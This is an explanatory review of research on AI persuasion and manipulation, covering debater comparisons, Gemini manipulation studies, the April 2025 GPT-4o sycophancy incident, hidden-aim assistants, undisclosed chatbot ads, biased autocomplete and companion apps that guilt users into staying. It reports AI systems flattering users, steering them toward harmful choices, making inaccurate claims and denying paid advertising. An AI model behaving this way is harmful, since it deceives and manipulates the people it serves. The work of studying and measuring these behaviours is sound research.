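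Instructions had an effect comparable to that of post-training. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, most of them based on theories of persuasion. An AI told to use facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for one told only to be persuasive. Some well-known techniques did worse than that simple instruction, including moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which a persuader asks open questions and listens without judgement.

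Personalisation added at most one point to the persuasive effect, although many people worry that AI will find the perfect argument for each voter. The researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine facts such as age and party. But an assistant could learn much more from a year of someone's private conversations than from a few survey answers, so this result is stronger evidence against the risk from targeted political messages than against the risk from long-term use of one product.

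Combining the strongest model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. This supports the critics in one respect, because the effect rises less than threefold from the unassisted Llama 3.1 8B to the strongest combination, while the number of people who use a system can vary by a factor of a million.

### Why more facts can mean less truth

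The most persuasive AIs were usually those that made the most checkable factual claims. When told to use facts, the later GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with a persuasion gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

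Many of the extra claims were wrong. Overall, 81% of claims were rated more true than false, but accuracy fell as the models became more persuasive. When the later GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. It was also about 13 points less accurate than the August 2024 version. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

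False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade better. More likely, a model prompted to produce many facts quickly also produces more false ones. Either way, a persuasion score alone cannot distinguish a model that informs people from one that misleads them, because two models could both score 10 points while one gets twice as many facts wrong.

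In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the top two candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Conversations of three to five rounds shifted people's preferences between the candidates by more than traditional video advertisements typically do.

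*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work as showing that here too the AI persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, two commentators quoted in Nature Asia (2025), warn that such models can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when explicitly told to be truthful. If a model has less information, or more false information, about one side, neutral instructions won't make its influence neutral. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put some on their guard. A voter who asks an ordinary assistant about tax policy might not expect persuasion.

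### Do the 2026 results make the model more important?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, provides a stronger argument that the model itself contributes to the persuasive effect. Its first three experiments compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders on ten UK policy questions. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

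| Persuader | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The expert debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win a £1,000 prize. Those who returned for coaching could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

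The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The limit, which a company can impose without changing the model, reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 4 points, more than Hackenburg and colleagues expected a hundredfold increase in computing power to add.

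These results show that current models are very capable persuaders. Even at human speed, the AI matched debaters who had practised for years, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 consistently did best among the models tested. An AI that beats world-champion debaters is well past the Medium level of OpenAI's old framework, at least in text, but it isn't necessarily the "country-wide change agent" of the High level.

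The study provides much less evidence about whether the newest model is the most worrying. It compared AI with people and included no small or weak models. GPT-4o, by then an old model, was among the AI persuaders. The average effect, about 13 points, was no higher than the 15.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for the best combination of 2025 models and methods. This comparison is rough because the issues and control groups differed, but it gives no sign that a year of progress in AI brought a large increase in persuasion. A developer would learn more by asking whether its model can hold a fluent, fact-filled conversation than whether it is the most advanced available.

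In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. That is a large difference, but the sums were small and the money was a windfall. The researchers changed the AI's instructions for this task, telling it to explain what a donation would achieve. Earlier work had found that conversations full of general information were less effective at getting people to act, so a model's score for changing opinions may be a poor guide to how well it changes behaviour.

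Participants were bad at noticing false claims in these conversations. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. So the accuracy of a persuasive AI depends mainly on the people who train, instruct and check it.

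### How long the effect lasts

All the effects above come from ratings made right after a conversation. A month later, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of the people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect in their study lasted more than a month.

In the 2026 study, which has the longest follow-up, 2,782 participants took another survey in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was gone within about four and a half months. Most of the AI's effect disappeared, but it lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' effect, which counts against the idea that AI persuades only by overwhelming people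 for a few minutes.

The studies suggest that opinions slip back quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. Losing about 60% of the effect in a month implies a weekly persistence of about 0.80 in the repetition formula, while losing about 85% in ten months implies about 0.96. These values are rough because the studies used different models and issues and the ten-month figure is uncertain, but they differ enough to show that a single follow-up can't establish the cumulative effect of repeated conversations. Studies lasting several weeks address that more directly.

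No published comparison shows whether more capable models change people's minds for longer. A threshold based on the immediate effect would not distinguish between two models with the same initial effect, even if one changed people's minds for an hour and the other for a year.

### One model in different settings

Google DeepMind ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro to test how much its results depend on the subject and the country (Akbulut et al.). The 10,101 participants, from the UK, the US and India, made a choice about public policy, a hypothetical investment or a fictional health supplement. A third of them read one-sided information cards. The others talked to Gemini, which secretly promoted one option. In half of these conversations, Gemini had explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the other half, it had the same kind of hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone.

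The AI's effect varied widely by subject. Among people who at first preferred the other investment, 65% switched after talking to the explicitly manipulative AI and 62% after talking to the version without explicit manipulation, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. On public policy, nearly half switched sides after talking to either version, compared with 31% of those who read the cards. On health, 55% switched with the explicitly manipulative AI and 41% with the other version, which was no more persuasive than the cards (46%).

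People's actions changed less than their opinions. About 60% of people who talked to either version put bonus money into their chosen investment, compared with 52% of card readers. AI also slightly increased petition signing, but it had no reliable effect on political donations or buying a supplement.

The AI may have done badly on health for several reasons. Gemini's safeguards may have made it more cautious, and participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable on this subject. The health cards were also written as reviews from ordinary users, and they were more convincing than the other cards. So the differences between subjects partly reflect how convincing the cards were.

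Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For instance, they were more likely to sign petitions and commit money on public policy, though fewer became more convinced of their existing view. These comparisons pooled the AI and card groups, so they show that responses to the whole exercise differed by country, but not necessarily that AI was more effective in one country. They are still a good reason not to assume that a score from British participants applies in India.

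The researchers also counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Gemini used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when explicitly instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when not. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive on policy. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, while attacks on an out-group and doubts about other sources of information were associated with more change. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have used fear more often when someone was already resisting.

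Counting manipulative tactics therefore can't replace measuring their effects on people. The count is still useful to anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong even when it fails. But it is partly unreliable, because an AI judge identified the tactics, and it agreed with human reviewers only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases.

Akbulut and colleagues accept the central premise of the argument about accumulative harm, that low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to society. They designed their studies to detect minor harm partly for this reason and partly because deliberately causing serious harm to participants would be unethical. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes these evaluations as the basis for Google's testing for manipulation. But the studies only measure the rate of influence per participant and don't multiply it by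 the number of Gemini users. King also notes that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

### When most models cross the line

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) goes further than Google's studies by comparing many models. For most of the risks it covers, it sorts models using a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. Models below the yellow line are suitable for routine deployment, those in the yellow zone between the lines need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and those above the red line should not be developed or deployed until the risk falls. For persuasion, most of the models fell in the yellow zone and none crossed the red line.

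In the test with people, 8,913 participants discussed subjects such as nuclear energy and a ban on disposable plastics with models that tried to reverse their opinions. The success rate ranged from 41% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4. The test compared participants' answers with their own earlier ones rather than with those of a control group. Some people who start with an extreme opinion will give a milder one the second time anyway, which the test would count as success.

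Success rates were much higher when the models tried to persuade another AI. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its stated opinion in up to 94% of conversations. The models' ranking also changed, with GPT-4o second from the bottom at persuading people but second from the top at persuading o4-mini. Tests between AIs are cheap, and Shanghai AI Lab sees some promise in them if researchers can correct the bias. For now, a developer that relied on such a test could badly misjudge how persuasive a model is to people.

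Shanghai AI Lab concludes that size is not a reliable predictor of manipulation risk. In a test about how to vote on public issues, again with o4-mini as the audience, Qwen3 8B succeeded 93% of the time, while Llama 3.1 405B, about fifty times its size, succeeded only 66% of the time. But within the Llama 3.1 family, the rate rose with size, from 57% to 64% to 66%. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that size helps among models with similar training, but differences in training can easily outweigh it. The lab also found that models with higher scores on general ability tests tended to persuade better, so the model itself does matter.

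Most current models fall in the yellow zone, so the line is little use in deciding which of them to hold back. It could still justify safeguards for all of them, but it would then be closer to a rule for a whole type of product than to a way of stopping an unusually dangerous model.

A persuasion score measures roughly how far a model moves strangers in one conversation, and a thorough test with the best known instructions and training would probably detect a model far more persuasive than any seen so far. Much of the remaining effect depends on whoever runs the model. If a campaign group builds a chatbot on a model that its developer has already tested, the group decides whether the chatbot argues for one side, how many facts it puts in a reply, whether anybody checks them, and who sees it. The developer keeps some control after release, because it can retrain the model or limit what its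 customers may do. The original score doesn't reflect any of these later decisions, including a decision to put the chatbot in front of ten million voters.

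## What do product design and repeated use add?

OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT and designs the product around it. In April 2025, it released an update that had passed the company's tests but accidentally caused ChatGPT to flatter users. The update changed how the model treated people by default, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

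By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how such updates work. In post-training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Separate signals track whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users, and the model's personality depends on how much weight each signal gets.

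OpenAI's April update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed.

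Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the update, including tests of behaviour, generally gave good results. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Expert staff also spent time talking to the model, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance but no launch test for sycophancy.

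OpenAI relied on good A/B test results despite the unease of a few testers. Simon Willison (2025), who blogs about language models, considers this the biggest mistake. The A/B test was a poor basis for the decision because many users enjoy sycophancy, so a test based on user approval will tend to score this fault as an improvement.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

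OpenAI missed the problem before release but noticed it about three days after. That is encouraging for relying on monitoring, but this was an easy case because ChatGPT's tone had changed abruptly and users complained. If an update had instead given ChatGPT a slight political lean, few users would have noticed anything to complain about.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that no single default personality could suit everyone. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. Neither account estimates how many people the flattery harmed.

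In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes create a kind of gate based on how a model normally behaves. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework nine days before the rollout began. Keeping it might not have helped, since a model can flatter people more without getting any better at changing their minds.

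*Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, a post by someone whose team once built tests for this sort of behaviour, supports the view that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy, and examines what such tests would have shown and whether the fix worked. Restoring the old version removed the new fault, but people at OpenAI had been discussing GPT-4o's sycophancy for some time before April.

### Giving the same model a hidden aim

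OpenAI made ChatGPT a flatterer unintentionally, but a company could deliberately steer its users with a paragraph of instructions. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) built three assistants from GPT-4o. The first had instructions to serve the user. The second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a particular harmful option, with a scoring scheme that awarded 100 points for success and none if the user picked the best option. The third had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

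Each of the 233 participants played a user with a preset problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a conflict with a close friend. They rated four options, talked to one of the assistants for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. On the emotional problems, 42% of decisions shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with either manipulative assistant, compared with 13% after a conversation with the neutral one. On purchases, about 60% of decisions shifted to a harmful option with the manipulative assistants. The figure for the neutral assistant is 28% in the paper's results section and 36% in its abstract, but the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

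The list of tactics made no clear difference, much as explicit instructions to manipulate added little to Gemini's persuasiveness on public policy. At least three-quarters of participants in every group found their assistant helpful. On purchases, 29% of participants whose assistant had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, so the more elaborate manipulation may have been easier to spot.

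These percentages probably overstate what would happen in a real shop. Participants spent no money, and the products had no names or brands they could recognize. The difference between the assistants is more trustworthy, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. All three assistants used GPT-4o, so a capability score for the model would not have shown this difference.

### Advertisements

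Advertising gives companies an ordinary commercial reason to add such an aim. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT and worked products into its answers. Their software guessed each user's interests and personality from the conversation, chose a relevant item from a list of 6,556 products and brands, and instructed the model to mention it. The 179 American participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter. They thought the study was about the chatbot's personality. Some saw no ads, some unlabelled ads, and some ads with a small "Sponsored" link.

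People who used the GPT-4o version rated its answers more credible and helpful when they contained unlabelled ads than when they contained no ads. Some mistook the product links for references. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" label didn't notice it, and at most four clicked it. Roughly 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads instead, and one complained that it had denied being paid to advertise.

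Tang and colleagues also ran every version on the older GPT-3.5, and people who saw unlabelled ads from that model had the most negative feelings about the products. Testing both models split the 179 participants into six groups of about 30, which is too few to measure differences in ratings precisely.

Tang and his colleague Kang Shin wrote in Inside Retail in 2026 that the ads had influenced people's choices about products. This slightly overstates their evidence, which is mainly ratings and participants' own accounts of how the chatbot had affected them. Only seven people clicked on any link in the chatbot's answers. Tang and Shin also note that OpenAI, which was then introducing ads in ChatGPT, had said it would not let ads alter the chatbot's replies. The experiment tested a different product from ChatGPT as long as OpenAI keeps to this policy, though a company could drop such a policy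 quickly.

### Suggestions while people write

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what these people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

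In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work with two experiments on 2,582 participants. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote, while an assistant suggested biased completions for their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the positions the suggestions favoured. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, which would be about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale. That is as large as the effect of the AI that outdid elite debaters, but the figure comes from a news aggregator's summary, so it is only a rough guide.

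According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did, and warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift. The researchers' explanation is that people come to hold views they write out themselves. This can't be the whole explanation if, as Particle.news reports, attitudes shifted even when people rejected the suggested text. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, suggests that a suggestion draws the writer's attention to one way of looking at the subject, and the next idea tends to follow from it. The study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect, but this explanation would also apply to people who never accept a suggestion.

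Naaman calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The article also describes a worry, prompted by his team's work, that a biased model could sway a whole population. The experiments support part of that worry by showing that biased suggestions affect the people who write with them, but the researchers introduced the bias deliberately. The experiments don't show whether the assistants in ordinary email and word-processing software have the same bias, or whether their users write about politics often enough for it to matter.

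Disclosure also looks like a weak remedy. Many people in the advertising experiment overlooked the label, which a designer could fix by making it bigger, but the warnings in the writing experiments made no meaningful difference even though people received them.

### When users try to leave

Companion apps offer an AI friend or partner, and many earn more money the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, another language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving.

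In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, such as making users feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app and the only one of the six that sold no premium extras, used none. This fits the explanation that the business model is to blame, but one app isn't enough to prove it. The audit also doesn't show whether the companies planned these replies. On Character.ai, for example, users create the characters, so a clingy reply to a goodbye might come from whoever wrote the character.

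De Freitas and his colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, choose a goodbye message and receive one of six replies at random. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other tactics, which included pleading and pretending to grab the user's arm, kept people for between 42 and 63 seconds.

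The teaser made people curious, and anger helped explain why they sent more messages, often to tell the companion off. Enjoyment didn't seem to be why they stayed. The researchers randomised the replies but not the emotions, so the evidence about why people stayed is weaker than the evidence that they did. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to go. Another experiment found that the teaser worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

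Companies may avoid such tactics if they drive customers away. To test this risk, the researchers showed another 1,137 people a short exchange and asked how they would react. The pleading and the arm-grabbing made people much more likely to say that they would quit the app or warn others about it. The teaser, which had kept people longest, had no detectable effect on either, so competition between apps may not get rid of it.

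The average effect could still be very small. In two of the researchers' three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in about 12% of chats. If 37% of those goodbyes drew a manipulative reply, and each reply added 44 seconds (the average across the five tactics), the average conversation would be about two seconds longer. That would not harm most users, but someone who already finds it hard to stop using the app might encounter the tactic every evening.

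### Trials lasting four weeks

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

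The revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of these randomised conditions on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The first version, from March 2025, had attributed slightly lower loneliness and dependence to the voices, after adjusting for time spent on ChatGPT. That adjustment is risky because the voice itself affected usage. People with the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those with text, so comparing only people with similar usage partly undoes the random assignment.

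Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their answers at the start. The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and the topic but not the amount of use, so this is only a correlation, and loneliness may also lead people to use ChatGPT more. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how using ChatGPT affects people compared with going without it.

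Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did randomise exposure. They also varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with the user, for instance by expressing emotions or confiding in them. To do this, they used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. They made five versions of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from very cold to very warm. In one trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later.

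In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because engagement ratings had fallen somewhat for the warm versions and risen somewhat for the cold ones. Ratings that companies collect after brief trials would therefore overstate how much people keep liking a warm personality. This helps explain OpenAI's mistake in April 2025, although warmth and flattery are different traits.

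Attachment, by contrast, grew over time. Participants rated each week how sad they felt when conversations ended, and those with warm versions scored 6 points higher. Sadness rose in every group by about 1.9 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions. Over the same weeks, people felt less understood by the AI. Kirk and colleagues interpret this combination as liking something less while wanting it more, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. They found no discernible benefit to people's psychological and social health after four weeks.

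Appeal and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth, so a test of peak capability that set warmth to its maximum would find a weaker effect than a milder setting produces. The researchers also found that commercial models had been getting warmer since 2023. The typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama with a little over a quarter of the maximum dose.

People who discussed emotional subjects relied on the AI more than people who discussed UK policy, and the gap widened from 7 to 10 points over the month. Giving the AI a memory of earlier chats did not change how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this was general.

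### Where persuasion and dependence meet

Biased writing suggestions and assistants with hidden aims count as persuasion because they change people's opinions or choices. The farewell tactics also count because they get people to stay, and most of them are manipulation because they work on guilt or curiosity without giving the user a good reason to stay. Sadness at losing access to a chatbot is distress, and wanting to take every problem to it is dependence, but neither implies a change of opinion.

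Dependence can still increase persuasion by increasing exposure. In the repetition formula, a weekly conversation that moves a user by 0.1 point, with a weekly persistence of 0.9, eventually produces a shift of 1 point. If the user becomes attached to the assistant and has the same conversation every day, the shift eventually reaches about 6.7 points. This generously assumes that each daily conversation has as much effect as a weekly one would. Even so, a feature that only brings people back more often could increase the assistant's effect on their beliefs.

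Attachment might also make each conversation more persuasive. Kirk and colleagues found that people relied more on the warm versions, and their measure of reliance included acting on the AI's advice. Sabour and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more made somewhat worse purchases, but the association could be due to chance (p = 0.09). None of these experiments tested the effect directly by making a random subset of people more attached to an assistant and then having it argue for a policy.

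These studies also did not follow the people most likely to come to harm. Sabour and colleagues screened out anyone with a mental or physical health condition, as researchers testing manipulation should. Kirk and colleagues studied adults under continuous monitoring, but according to one report, 70% of American teenagers have used AI for companionship.

The effects of a year's use are even harder to judge from these trials. If sadness at the end of conversations kept growing by 1.9 points a week, it would rise by about 100 points in a year, which is the full range of the scale. The growth must therefore slow or stop at some point. Kirk and colleagues' data can't show when, because most of the rise came in the fourth week, when participants were about to lose their daily access.

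## Has AI persuasion changed opinions or behaviour at scale outside experiments?

The people in these trials talked to a chatbot because researchers recruited and usually paid them. Outside trials, an AI has to get someone's attention before it can persuade them. Several writers who accept that AI does very well in experiments doubt that it has changed many minds elsewhere, and nobody has shown that it has. This doubt is a problem for both sides of the argument about thresholds, because if hardly anyone has persuasive conversations with AI, small effects don't add up to much, and a model that outdoes champion debaters in a test may still do no harm after release.

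### What an experiment skips

Experiments on political persuasion usually begin with the participant in front of the chatbot and the topic already chosen. In ordinary life, a chatbot can change what someone does only if that person comes across it, chooses to discuss the topic, stays long enough to hear the case, changes their mind, keeps the new opinion and acts on it. Experiments measure the change of mind well, and a few follow people long enough to see whether it lasts or leads to action. They mostly skip the earlier steps, though people can drop out at each of them.

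If a chatbot moves people by 5 points on a 100-point scale and 2% of a population talks to it, the average shift across the population is 0.1 point. If 40% of the shift remains a month later, which is about what the follow-ups found, the average falls to 0.04 point. In a country of 100 million people with opinions spread evenly over the scale, that would leave about 40,000 people on the other side of the midpoint, and not all of them would act on it. The 5-point shift applies only to people who had the conversation, and is 125 times the lasting average effect on the country.

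Sceptics do the same multiplication as critics of thresholds, but with a smaller number of people. They count only those who discuss one contested subject with an AI that favours a side, while critics tend to count everyone who uses an assistant.

### What a conversation costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify the steps that experiments leave out. They use the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it.

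Two experiments with more than 10,000 people measured acceptance. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to some participants that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. In the second, a newer Claude model did no better than real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

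To measure reception, Chen and colleagues had to find people willing to talk. They spent about $200 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat with an AI, and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote anything. Offering a $1 reward lowered the cost of each conversation, but of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement, only 73 wrote two or more messages. Recruiting on Prolific, a website for paid survey-takers, was cheaper still. They then compared these costs with the price of YouTube ads that viewers can't skip.

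| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an ordinary Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbots come out cheaper than ads only because of how Chen and colleagues adjusted the effects. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an ad's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that the chatbots would lose none of their effect. With the median answer, an ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. If the chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded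 voter.

That second adjustment is probably too large, since someone who accepts an invitation and types replies is paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. But assuming no loss is too generous. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, and they found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than Prolific participants did.

Chatbots were also hard to scale up. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so on these assumptions chatbot conversations with all of them would win 5,500 votes. Showing the $1 offer to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, or 294,000 using the median expert's figure of 14%. All these figures count each person persuaded to support a policy as a vote won, so they overstate the effect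 of both methods. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than ordinary campaigning, but expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

Chatbots have since become more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models on two issues and found they shifted attitudes more than campaign ads did. This improves the odds of persuading someone who is already talking to a chatbot, but it doesn't make it easier to get people into a conversation. At $2.39 per conversation, a chatbot would need a lasting effect of about 33 points to compete with an ad that costs $7 per persuaded voter. A campaign would gain more from a cheaper way to start conversations than from a somewhat better model.

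### The search for real cases

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts the experimental results but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether a chatbot is meant to help people quit smoking or is run by a cult. He cites Chen and colleagues' estimates as a sign that persuasion is now cheap, at least in theory. Those estimates are heavily skewed in the chatbot's favour, so his sceptical conclusion has more support than he claims.

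While Simon's argument is about what to expect, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked at what had happened, focusing on elections and social media, and found no sign that AI was changing minds. His main example is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost badly. He argues that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

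This is good evidence against a large effect. Buying the most AI-made advertising clearly doesn't give anyone a decisive advantage. The evidence about small effects is much weaker, because a four-point polling error would hide a shift of 0.04 points or even a full point. Polls also include people who were persuaded before they were surveyed, so only later persuasion would show up as a polling error. Finally, this evidence concerns AI-generated ads, whereas the experiments with the largest effects tested conversations.

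Some campaigns tried using chatbots to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* gives figures for two. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) had an exchange with the chatbot. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent more than 3 million texts and got 35,000 conversations (about 1.2%). Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, said that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay for at least an hour. Tadepalli attributes the 10% to 20% figure to Parsi's campaign, but it is Vector's claim about its own work. If it is right, only about one in 400 to one in 800 of the people Vector texts has a long conversation.

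These rates are close to the 2% in the worked example, and they describe only the people a campaign chose to text. If each of Vector's conversations had the lasting effect Chen and colleagues found, the firm would have won over about 1,750 people across all its races, too few for any poll to detect. Most of the campaigns and firms that CBS News describes worked for Democrats, so someone could use the same polling error to argue, with no better justification, that AI texting had been a great success.

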